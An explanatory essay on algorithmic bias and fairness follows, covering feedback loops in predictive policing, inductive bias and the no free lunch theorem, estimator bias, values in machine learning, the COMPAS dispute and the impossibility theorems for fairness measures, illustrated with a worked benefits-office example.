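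Suppose the benefits office uses k-means to choose sites for two advice centres along a road. Group A has 1,000 claimants, half living at kilometre 0 and half at kilometre 4. Group B has 20, all living at kilometre 10. The method puts the centres at kilometre 0 and about kilometre 4.2, so everyone in group A lives within about 0.2 kilometres of a centre, while group B has to travel 5.8 kilometres. If the office uses the same addresses but minimizes the average squared distance for whichever group is worse off, the centres go to kilometres 2 and 10.

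A similar problem arose in Britain in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic and officials used a model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. According to Stinson, the model relied so heavily on each school's past results that a pupil could not receive the top grade if nobody at the school had ever achieved it. On average, pupils at private schools gained and pupils at state schools in poor areas lost. The model had every school's past results, so Stinson attributes the fault to how it used them to grade individuals.

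Compression can also make a model worse at rare cases. Developers often shrink a trained network, for example by deleting the weights that contribute least, so that it runs on a cheaper computer or a phone. Weights that help only with unusual cases contribute little to average performance, so developers are likely to delete them first. If a group makes up 2% of cases and its error rate rises from 5% to 25%, overall accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points, and a developer who checks only the overall figure may not notice.

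Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* that such design choices can cause or worsen bias. She also mentions the length of training and differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. Differential privacy works partly by adding noise, which can hide a pattern that appears in only a few people's records.

Hooker argues that developers can't rely on better data alone because real data are messy and nobody can predict every feature that will cause trouble. Bridewell and colleagues describe how a well-meant correction can go wrong. A developer who notices too few low-income households in a sample might add more from one convenient region. The proportions would then look right, but the model would learn what poverty looks like in that region and fail elsewhere.

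LeCun preferred to reduce the bias by showing the network every category equally often during training. One of his critics reasonably answered that this was itself an algorithmic choice. The Verge notes that a dataset accurately reflecting the British population would be mostly white, so a developer who shows the groups equally often deliberately departs from an accurate sample. The statistician Kareem Carr objected to the whole argument, saying that changing either the data or the algorithm could reduce the bias. If both work, it makes little sense to ask which one is "the" cause, and a developer might as well start with whichever is easier to change.

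### When a model's outputs become its data

In many systems, the model's outputs determine what people record next, and the next version of the model learns from those records. This differs from how developers usually think of data, as something that exists before the model.

Many recommendation services, for example, use collaborative filtering, which suggests items that similar users liked. Stinson explains that a new song isn't recommended because it has no ratings, so few people hear and rate it, while a popular song keeps gaining ratings because the service keeps recommending it. Two equally good songs can end up with very different audiences because one got a handful of early ratings. Stinson cites a study suggesting that something similar has happened in academic research since Google Scholar launched, with more citations going to the most-cited 5% of papers.

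Predictive policing can create a more harmful loop. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but officers have patrolled the north more heavily, so the police have records of 300 incidents there and 200 in the south. They can send out 100 patrols a week, and one patrol in five records an incident. The loop then works as follows:

1. The model learns from the records that 60% of incidents happen in the north, and predicts the same for next week.
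2. The police send 60 patrols to the north and 40 to the south.
3. Officers record 12 incidents in the north and 8 in the south.
4. The developer adds these to the records, which now show 312 incidents in the north and 208 in the south, still 60% and 40%.

Each week's new records appear to confirm the prediction, and more data will never show that the districts are equal. If the police send every patrol to the district with the higher prediction, the error grows. After 50 weeks they will have 1,300 records from the north and still only 200 from the south, which raises the north's share to 87%.

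In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues modelled this process mathematically as drawing balls from an urn, with one colour for each of two districts. The police patrol the district whose colour is drawn, and if they find a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, nearly all the patrols eventually go there.

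The researchers' remedy resembles the reweighting that the benefits office used. It gives an incident less weight if the police were likely to patrol that district anyway. Dividing the week's incidents by each district's share of patrols gives 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 for the north and 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 for the south, which correctly shows that the districts have equal amounts of crime. Ensign and colleagues also found that adding residents' crime reports, which don't depend on patrols, weakens the loop but doesn't remove it.

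In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions to police forces, to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Estimates based on a national survey suggested that drug use was spread widely across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few areas, and so were the predictions. Officers following them would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. When Lum and Isaac simulated officers finding 20% more crime in the targeted places, the algorithm rated crime there as even more likely.

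Neither study observed a police force acting on the predictions, so both show only what could happen. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by PredPol co-founder P. Jeffrey Brantingham and two colleagues, reports a field experiment in Los Angeles in which officers did act on them. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's predictions and days when they used human analysts' predictions. This suggests that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts in that respect, but the analysts' predictions could have had the same bias.

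Feedback can fairly be described as sample bias, since the police collect a skewed sample of crimes. But cleaning the old records once would not be enough, because the way the police use the model keeps producing skewed ones. The choice of which outcome to predict also matters, as it did in Rambachan and Roth's simulation of police searches. A model that predicted incidents per patrol would predict one incident for every five patrols in both districts.

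### Critics of the word "bias"

The disputes so far are about where bias comes from. Some critics think that the word itself misdescribes the harm.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Su Lin Blodgett, Solon Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology. It found that their reasons for studying bias were often vague or inconsistent, and that many of their methods for measuring or reducing it did not match those reasons. It asked researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, to whom, in what way, and why.

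Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the 1996 definition of biased computer systems, made a political objection in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They argued that treating bias as a technical puzzle diverts attention from whether anyone should build a system at all. Fixing the bias could even do harm. For example, making face recognition work equally well on everyone also makes it easier for the authorities to watch people whom older software often failed to recognize.

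In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Mike Zajko (2020) prefers to discuss inequality rather than bias. He observes that LeCun's explanation places the fault outside AI, in the data, where developers can treat it as somebody else's problem. He calls most AI "conservative" because it preserves the existing social order, whatever its developers' politics. For example, developers can reduce bias in the usual sense by giving the police more accurate predictions, but they have then accepted that policing is the right way to provide security. Zajko wants this assumption to be open to question. He does not claim that radical change is always good, only that a conservative default rules out changes that might be good.

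Newer work describes harms that can't be traced to any single prediction. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticizes researchers for treating people as isolated data points when many systems work on networks and rankings. Suppose a navigation app correctly calculates that one street is a minute faster than another and sends all 1,000 pedestrians down it. The shops on the other street lose their passing trade. If those shopkeepers mostly belong to one ethnic group, the app has created a large disparity between groups, even though every prediction was accurate and the app may hold no information about the shopkeepers. Ferrara attributes such effects to the interaction between a network's structure and the system's objective.

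These criticisms show that a system with equal error rates can still be unjust, but not that researchers should stop measuring error rates. Blodgett and colleagues ask for more precise definitions, and a measurable definition is usually more precise than a general complaint about bias. Powles and Nissenbaum are right that a false positive rate can't settle whether a government should use face recognition, but a government that already uses it needs to know whom the system wrongly flags. In *D.H.*, the Roma applicants won largely because they could produce figures. Reformers would also need to measure inequality, Zajko's preferred subject, to find out whether a radical change has reduced it.

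Measurements can also detect discrimination that a comparison of outcomes would miss. Suppose a missed report raises the benefits office model's score more for people in group B than for people in group A, and a change of address raises it less. The two effects might cancel out, so that the model flags the same share of each group while applying different rules to them. Ferrara and his co-authors look for this by calculating how much each input contributed to each person's score, then training a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If it predicts better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently.

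Ferrara criticizes careless measurement as well as narrow definitions. Auditors commonly calculate one figure for each group and compare the gap with a fixed limit, which ignores sampling error. If the true false positive rate is 10%, a measured rate of 20% among 25 correctly paid claimants of a particular ethnic origin, sex and age group could easily be due to chance. Ferrara proposes using statistical tests that adapt to group size and reporting the smallest disparity they could detect. For a very small group, that may be larger than any disparity likely to exist, in which case an audit that finds nothing is no evidence that the model treats the group fairly.

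## Why no model can learn without assumptions

A developer can correct a skewed sample, relabel old files or choose a fairer objective, but must still make assumptions about how new cases resemble old ones. Tom Mitchell gave the standard argument for this in his 1980 report. The argument depends only on counting, so it applies to models of crystals or handwriting as much as to models of people.

### Eight rules that fit the same files

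Suppose the benefits office records three yes/no facts about each claimant: whether they missed an income report, whether they moved house, and whether they have a second job. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible kinds of claimant. A rule labels each kind as overpaid or correctly paid, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. To keep things simple, assume that one of them is exactly right. The office has files on five of the eight kinds:

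| Missed a report | Moved house | Second job | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Correct |
| Yes | No | No | Overpaid |
| No | Yes | No | Correct |
| Yes | Yes | No | Overpaid |
| No | No | Yes | Correct |
| Yes | No | Yes | ? |
| No | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |

The five files rule out 248 of the 256 rules. The other eight fit the files perfectly, one for each way of filling in the three question marks. Suppose a new claimant missed a report and has a second job but hasn't moved. Four of the eight rules label this person as overpaid and four as correctly paid. The split is the same for the other two unseen kinds, so a majority vote among the rules always produces a tie. Files on two more kinds would leave two rules, which would give the last kind opposite labels.

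The office has to use something other than the files to choose among the eight rules. If it considers only rules that use a single fact, only one of the eight remains, "flag everyone who missed a report", and it flags the new claimant. Another of the eight flags people who missed a report and have only one job, so it clears the new claimant. An office that knew the tax authorities already checked the wages of people with two jobs might reasonably prefer that rule.

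Both preferences are inductive biases. According to Waters and Honenberger, Mitchell's examples included knowledge of the subject, the intended use of the result, and a preference for simplicity. A method with no inductive bias could only look up old files and would have no answer for a new kind of claimant.

Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem in practice. Twenty yes/no facts allow 1,048,576 kinds of claimant, and files on all 10,000 of the office's claimants would cover less than 1% of those kinds. An inductive bias doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Waters and Honenberger point out that one of the rules that fit the old cases gets every new case wrong.

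### No free lunch

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) turned this kind of counting into a theorem about averages. In the office's example, any set of predictions for the three unseen kinds makes no errors under one of the eight rules, one error under three, two errors under another three, and three errors under the last. Averaged over the eight rules, that is 1.5 errors out of 3, or 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

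The general result is the "no free lunch" theorem. All learning methods have the same average error rate on inputs outside the training sample if every possible target function counts equally. A target function is the true rule that connects inputs with outcomes.

The theorem applies even to methods that look absurd. In cross-validation, a developer fits several candidate methods to part of the data, tests them on the rest, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert compared this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one with the most errors. The two perform equally well when averaged over all target functions.

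An obvious objection is that the world isn't like that. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that counting all target functions equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. However many files the office has read, half of the remaining target functions label the next new kind of file as overpaid and half as correctly paid. All methods do equally well under this assumption because none of them can learn anything.

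Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the equal weighting of target functions is a mathematical tool, not a description of the world. He adds that rejecting it doesn't by itself justify any method. Some target functions may well be more common than others, but they could be the ones that favour anti-cross-validation. Someone who recommends cross-validation therefore needs a reason to think that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has the burden of proof, because he has given no good reason for the equal weighting.

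Mitchell's conclusion doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald themselves defend a weaker theorem that needs no weighting: every method that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another method does well. So no method can succeed everywhere, and each has an inductive bias that determines where it succeeds.

### Why learning works anyway

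In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain why the theorem has so little effect in practice. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Almost all random data are incompressible. At most about one in 524,000 random strings of ones and zeros can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Real data usually contain patterns, so a short program can often reproduce the data.

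Neural networks seem to lean towards such patterns even outside the subjects they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data about airline delays and advertisement clicks into images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones, although the images had no spatial structure. Language models also favoured simple number sequences over complex ones, even before training. The researchers conclude that one flexible model with a preference for simplicity can handle many subjects.

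This is good evidence against the idea that every new problem needs a specially designed method. It doesn't show that a model can learn without assumptions, because a preference for simplicity is an inductive bias. Wolpert made the same reply to an earlier attempt to refute his theorem with the mathematics of compression. He said the attempt had simply assumed that some target functions were more likely than others.

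Assumptions can also provide a guarantee. Suppose the office fixes a list of N rules in advance and tests them on n files drawn by lottery. A standard result, which Goldblum and colleagues use in a more general form, implies that with at least 95% probability every rule on the list satisfies

error rate among all claimants ≤ error rate in the files + √((ln N + ln 20) / 2n)

With twenty yes/no facts, there are 42 rules that use at most one fact. If the office tests these rules on 1,000 files, the square root is 5.8 percentage points, so a rule that is wrong about 10% of the files is wrong about at most 15.8% of claimants. If the office allows every possible rule, the square root is more than 1,900 percentage points, which guarantees nothing.

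The formula limits only how much worse a rule can perform among all claimants than in the files, so the list may still contain no good rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that standard learning methods should be justified relative to such a list. The methods take a list of candidate rules, which someone has to choose, as an input alongside the data, and they can come close to the best rule on any list they are given.

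### Estimator bias and pooling

Estimator bias is different from inductive bias, and developers can often avoid it. As a formula,

estimator bias = average estimate over repeated samples − true value

A lottery of files gives the office an unbiased estimate of the overpayment rate. The office may still prefer a biased one, for a reason that follows from splitting the error into two parts. One part is the distance between a particular estimate and the average estimate. The other is the distance between the average estimate and the truth. Squaring their sum and averaging over many samples gives

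mean squared error = (estimator bias)² + variance

The variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. When a model predicts individual outcomes, there is also a third term for randomness that no model could predict. A change that adds a little bias can lower the total error if it reduces the variance by more. This is called the bias-variance trade-off, and Waters and Honenberger trace it to a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and two colleagues.

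Suppose a small group of claimants has a true overpayment rate of 20%, and the office has only 10 of its files, drawn by lottery. One unlucky draw could easily suggest 0% or 40%. The office could instead pull the estimate four fifths of the way towards 10%, the rate in the largest group:

| | The group's own files | Pulled four fifths of the way to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 20% | 12% |
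| Estimator bias | 0 | −8 points |
| Standard deviation | 12.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Root-mean-square error | 12.6 points | 8.4 points |

The second estimate is wrong on average, but it is usually closer to the truth. Statisticians call this pooling or shrinkage, because the estimate for the small group uses information from a larger one. The direction of the pull matters. If the office pulled the estimate towards 60% instead, it would average 52% and the typical error would rise to 32 points. Waters and Honenberger argue that, in the trade-off between bias and variance generally, added bias helps only if it is the right kind, and that a model with less bias and equally low variance would be better still.

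Pooling affects small groups most. The office might set the strength of the pull by adding 40 imaginary files to each group, with an overpayment rate of 10%. For a group with 10 real files, this gives the four-fifths pull in the table. For a group with 1,000 real files and the same true rate of 20%, the estimate averages 19.6%. The smaller group's estimate is therefore much closer to the majority's, even though the two groups are equally likely to have been overpaid.

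Whether this helps or harms the small group depends on whether its true rate is above or below the majority's. With a true rate of 20% and an estimate of 12%, its members face fewer investigations, but the office will also underestimate how many of them need help with their reports. If the true rate were 5%, the pooled estimate would average 9%, and the group's members would look almost twice as risky as they are. The error would persist even if the office repeated the exercise every year with 10 new files. With a true rate of 20%, the average of the pooled estimates would stay near 12%, while the average of the unpooled ones would approach 20%.

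The office could get the same accuracy without estimator bias by checking 23 of the group's files instead of 10. Pooling is therefore often a decision to save money, and the office should defend it as one. The exception is a group with no files, for which no unbiased estimate exists.

### "Learning needs bias, and bias is discrimination"

People sometimes use results like Mitchell's to argue that every learned model must discriminate:

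1. Every learned model needs bias.
2. Bias is discrimination.
3. Therefore every learned model discriminates.

The first premise is true if "bias" means inductive bias. The second is plausible only if it means systematic unfairness, as it did for Friedman and Nissenbaum. The conclusion follows only if "bias" means the same thing in both premises, and no single meaning makes both true.

If "bias" means inductive bias throughout, the second premise is false, because a network that tells apples from cucumbers has an inductive bias but doesn't discriminate against anyone. If it means discrimination throughout, the first premise has no support, because Mitchell's argument is about ties between rules and involves no groups of people. If it means estimator bias, both premises are false. Defining bias more broadly as breaking a symmetry doesn't help either, because every model breaks some symmetry,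 but many do so without wronging anyone.

Waters and Honenberger note that arguments like Mitchell's show that systems are biased only in a "very limited sense". In the preprint of their article, they describe that sense as unequal treatment of theories or data points rather than people.

Even so, how a model chooses between rules that fit the data equally well can matter a great deal to a particular group. Suppose many people in group B have second jobs and hardly anyone in group A does, and that people with second jobs who miss a report have been paid correctly. The office's single-fact rule will flag all of these people, most of whom will belong to group B. The other rule that fits the five files will flag none of them. The preference for simplicity has then put an ethnic group at a disadvantage, which is indirect discrimination if the office has no adequate justification.

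The office needed some inductive bias, but it could have chosen the other rule or first checked a few claimants of the kind it hadn't seen.

### Do values have to fill the gap?

Some philosophers have a better argument for a link between assumptions and morality. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) argues that even a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives could not build a value-free algorithm for use in the real world.

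She starts from underdetermination, the fact that any finite body of evidence fits more than one conclusion, as the five files fit eight rules. Scientists and engineers therefore need further principles for choosing between conclusions. Defenders of value-free science accept this but would allow only principles that help people find the truth, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency with accepted theories.

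Johnson replies, following the philosopher Helen Longino, that nobody can separate these principles cleanly from social values. One of her examples is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992. The trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between men and women, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. It was simpler to assume that all patients were alike, but Johnson argues that this assumption seemed natural only because researchers treated men as the standard case.

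Her second argument concerns inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false conclusion. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Johnson suggests that 75% accuracy might be acceptable in a program that switches on office lights when it detects people, but not in one that stops a car from hitting pedestrians.

The benefits office faces the same question when it chooses a threshold. If it investigates everyone whose probability of overpayment is above 40%, it accepts about 60 needless investigations for every 40 overpayments it finds among people just above the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, it would accept about 90 for every 10. The office cannot learn from old files, however many it has, how many correctly paid people it may investigate to recover one overpayment.

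A developer could reply that the model only supplies the probability, and that the office makes the value judgement. Some philosophers answer that reporting a probability of 35% already means accepting a claim that might be wrong, while others deny that stating a degree of confidence involves accepting anything. Johnson leaves this dispute partly open, but argues that a model confined to reporting probabilities would have very limited uses. She also cites evidence that risk scores influence judges' sentences, whatever the scores' makers intended.

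Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, objects that underdetermination alone doesn't show that learning depends on values, because beliefs about facts can also fill the gap between data and conclusions. A chemist who believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form can infer the form of all samples of a salt from a single sample. His main example is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. They designed it on the assumption that a feature detector useful in one part of an image would be useful in other parts, and that small shifts don't change which digit an image shows. Whether these assumptions about handwriting are true doesn't depend on anyone's values.

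Sterkenburg also considers the philosopher David Hume's argument that nothing ultimately justifies predicting the future from the past. Sterkenburg says that if Hume was right, moral values can't provide that justification either, because that would solve Hume's problem.

However, Sterkenburg accepts much of Johnson's conclusion. LeCun's team measured squared error instead of counting misread digits because their training procedure needed a smooth loss function. Considerations of truth alone didn't determine that choice, and Sterkenburg thinks any real system must involve some choices of this kind. He leaves open whether such practical considerations belong with ethical and social values. He doesn't try to answer the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally regard as the strongest argument of this type.

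Johnson's case is most convincing about thresholds, where the office has to weigh one person's inconvenience against public money. It is less convincing about inductive bias, since an assumption about handwriting may be correct. Even if she is right about both, a model can depend on values without discriminating. For example, an office that sets a high threshold to avoid inconveniencing people who were paid correctly is acting on a good value. But if Johnson is right, a developer can't defend a model by saying that the data alone determined it.

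### The bias paradox

A company whose model treats a group badly might defend it by arguing that every model is biased, so nobody can fairly object to this one. The philosopher Louise Antony described the underlying problem in 1993 and called it the bias paradox. If all inquiry depends on bias, it is unclear what grounds anyone has for condemning a particular bias.

*The Importance of Being Partial* (Antony, 2022) explains how the problem arose in feminist philosophy. From the 1980s, feminist scholars showed that male domination had distorted the results or methods of many academic fields. Some also argued that impartiality was an impossible ideal, because everyone sees the world from a limited position. The second criticism seemed to undermine the first, since it is hard to object to men's partiality after rejecting impartiality as a standard. *The bias paradox* describes the result as an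 apparent choice between objectivism and relativism, because without at least an ideal of impartiality, there seems to be no principled way to judge between the beliefs of people in different positions.

Antony's solution is to stop treating bias as a fault in itself. Children learn their first language from too little evidence to determine its grammar. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, she thinks they succeed because inborn biases limit the grammars they consider. Vision similarly relies on biases to construct a three-dimensional scene from a flat image. Without such biases, people would know less. According to Antony, bad biases are bad because they operate in the wrong context.

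One of Antony's examples is the human tendency to assume that members of a category share a hidden nature, which serves people well when they think about gold or tigers. She argues that social prejudice arises when ordinary biases like this operate in unfavourable circumstances. Similarly, a learned model's assumption that neighbouring addresses have similar risks is sensible for predicting floods. But in the benefits office's eastern district, where investigators had checked only people reported by their neighbours, the same assumption would extend an inflated estimate to nearly all of group B.

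Deciding whether a bias has misled someone also requires assumptions, but the people in a dispute usually share the ones they need. Wolpert observes that scientists argue about whether to prefer simple or smooth explanations, but that nobody disputes testing a prediction on data not used to make it, even though his theorem shows that this practice has no formal justification. A company that used such a test to sell its model can't reasonably reject the same test when it shows that the model fails for group B.

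Calling a model unjust also requires a moral standard. The Roma applicants in *D.H.* relied on a prohibition of discrimination that the Czech Republic had already accepted, and they did not have to show that they or the judges were free of all bias.

Antony says that in cases of injustice the problem lies with the environment and not with the biases. That is reasonable for children, who don't choose how they learn, but too generous to developers, who choose how their models learn. The benefits office can't end residential segregation, but it can remove addresses from its model, or check a random sample of claimants in the eastern district before relying on addresses.

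## Why measures of fairness conflict

Learning from examples requires assumptions, but those assumptions needn't put any particular group at a disadvantage. Another argument that models must be biased starts from the several ways researchers measure whether a model treats two groups equally. An imperfect model provably can't satisfy all of them when the groups' base rates differ. The proof is short and correct, but whether it makes bias inevitable depends on whether all of these measures actually measure bias.

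### What the measures compare

Besides the false positive rate, the measures use three rates. The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

| Measure | What has to be the same in each group | Other names |
|---|---|---|
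| Equal selection rates | Selection rate | Statistical parity, demographic parity |
| Equal error rates | False positive rate and miss rate | Error rate balance, equalized odds, separation |
| Equal precision | Precision of a yes/no flag | Predictive parity |
| Calibration | Share of people at each score who have the outcome | Sufficiency |

Equal selection rates make sense when members of both groups have the same claim to whatever the model distributes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this measure well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Equal error rates protect people who are alike in the outcome being predicted. For example, a correctly paid claimant would face the same risk of a needless investigation in either group.

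Calibration gives a score the same meaning for everyone. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that without calibration, an official has a reason to treat people with the same score differently. If a score of 30% meant a 20% risk in group A and a 40% risk in group B, investigators would soon learn to take group B's scores more seriously. According to *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021), calibration and equal precision are the most widely used kind of measure, partly because models trained only to predict well usually satisfy them.

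Calibrated scores don't guarantee equal precision. If most of the flagged people in one group score just above the threshold and most of those in the other score near 100%, flags will be right more often in the second group, even though the scores are calibrated in both.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the American news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Judges in Broward County, Florida, saw the scores when they decided whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with arrests over the next two years, counting any score above 4 as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

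| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (a new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation on error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, analysed the same data and rejected the accusation in *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on precision, meaning how often a high-risk label was right, which was about the same for both races. Other researchers found that the scores were also well calibrated.

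Some critics objected that ProPublica's threshold was too low and that 7 would have been more suitable. Chouldechova found large gaps in the error rates at that threshold too. ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing the data, as Matias Barenstein describes in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected precision but hardly changed the error rates on which ProPublica based its case.

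### Why the error rates had to differ

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers because the measures are linked by arithmetic. Suppose the benefits office's model has a precision of 50% and a miss rate of 40% in both groups. Group A has 800 overpaid claimants, and the model flags 60% of them, or 480. Since half of its flags are wrong, it also flags 480 of the group's 7,200 correctly paid people, which is a false positive rate of 6.7%. In group B, the model flags 240 of the 400 overpaid claimants and 240 of the 1,600 correctly paid people, so the false positive rate is 15%.

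Chouldechova expresses the same calculation as a formula, in which p is the base rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

The first fraction is 1/9 for group A and 1/4 for group B. If precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups, group B's false positive rate must therefore be 2.25 times group A's. A larger training sample or a better learning method could lower both rates, but the ratio would stay the same.

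The formula also explains most of the gap ProPublica found. With a precision of 61% and a miss rate of 38% for both races, COMPAS would still have had false positive rates of about 41% for Black defendants and 25% for white defendants, because the base rates differ.

The office could choose a model that satisfies other measures. Each of these hypothetical models makes two of the rates equal:

| | Selection rate, A / B | Precision, A / B | Miss rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B |
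|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision and miss rates | 12% / 24% | 50% / 50% | 40% / 40% | 6.7% / 15% |
| Equal error rates | 15% / 20% | 40% / 60% | 40% / 40% | 10% / 10% |
| Equal selection rates and precision | 15% / 15% | 50% / 50% | 25% / 62.5% | 8.3% / 9.4% |

If the model has equal error rates in both groups, 60% of its flags are wrong in group A and 40% in group B. If it instead has equal selection rates and precision, it finds three quarters of group A's overpayments but little more than a third of group B's.

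How much these differences matter depends on what the office does with a flag. Chouldechova illustrates this with a simple sentencing policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. For defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the maximum is a year longer than the minimum, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend would get about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend. Chouldechova excludes programmes that offer high-risk people help instead of punishment, since being flagged may then be an advantage.

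### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three requirements together: scores should be calibrated in each group, people with the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and people without the outcome should also have the same average score in both groups.

The main step of the proof needs only one equation. Let y be the average score of overpaid claimants and x the average score of correctly paid ones. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

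p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Rearranging this gives

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, so the base rates must be equal. For example, if overpaid claimants have an average score of 40% in both groups, correctly paid claimants must average 6.7% in group A and 15% in group B.

There are two exceptions. If the model predicts perfectly, y is 1 and x is 0, and the equation holds for any base rate. If the base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. The office could meet them by giving everyone the same score, though this would be useless for choosing whom to investigate.

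The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from. Kleinberg and colleagues say that it applies equally to human decision-makers, and *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* makes the same point about impossibility results in general. If the office replaced its model with experienced officials, their judgements would face the same conflict, so the theorem can't show that learned models are worse than people.

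### Whether every violation is a bias

The theorem shows that an imperfect score will violate at least one of the measures when base rates differ. This makes some bias inevitable only if every violation is a bias. That assumption is true under Danks and London's definition of bias as deviation from a standard, but it is uninformative, because anyone can invent a standard. If "bias" means unfair treatment, the assumption needs a moral argument.

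Suppose the office used a lottery to choose which of the 10,000 claimants to investigate. On average, the selection rates and both error rates would be equal across the groups, but 10% of the people drawn from group A would have been overpaid, compared with 20% of those drawn from group B. The lottery violates equal precision, yet it would be strange to call it biased against either group for that reason.

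The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that a perfectly fair predictor can violate almost all the fairness measures that researchers have proposed. In a simplified version of his example, there are two rooms of twenty people, and each person has a weighted coin. In the first room, ten coins land heads 90% of the time and ten land heads 10% of the time. In the second, the figures are 60% and 40%. Each coin is labeled with its true probability of heads, and the predictor forecasts heads whenever that number is above 50%.

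On average, half of the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second, and the miss rates differ in the same way. The predictor used each coin's own probability of heads and ignored the rooms, so it does not seem to have treated anyone unfairly. Hedden concludes that, of the measures he considers, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

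Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel reach a similar conclusion from statistics. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* summarizes their argument that measures comparing groups behave in counterintuitive ways and can harm the people they were meant to protect. If the benefits office began scoring another 1,600 members of group B who were obviously paid correctly, group B's false positive rate would fall from 15% to 7.5%, although the model would still wrongly flag the same 240 people. The office could also equalize the rates by wrongly investigating 600 more people in group A, which would help nobody in group B.

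The alternative is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. This holds all claimants to the same standard, but it usually leaves error rates unequal between groups.

Calibration is not enough for fairness either. If the office gave everyone in group A a score of 10% and everyone in group B a score of 20%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 15%, the office would investigate everyone in group B and nobody in group A. A defender of calibration must therefore also require the model to use the relevant information about each individual.

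The law professor Deborah Hellman defends error rates as a measure of fairness in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what officials should believe about someone, whereas fairness usually concerns what they do. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. She considers a difference in this ratio a reason to suspect unfairness, though not unfair in itself.

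Hellman's measure, the ratio of false positives to false negatives, differs between groups for COMPAS but not for the benefits office's model with equal precision and miss rates. In Broward County, COMPAS produced about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, but about 0.8 among white defendants, so its mistakes tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. In the benefits office's model, the ratio is 1.5 in both groups, even though group B's false positive rate is more than twice group A's.

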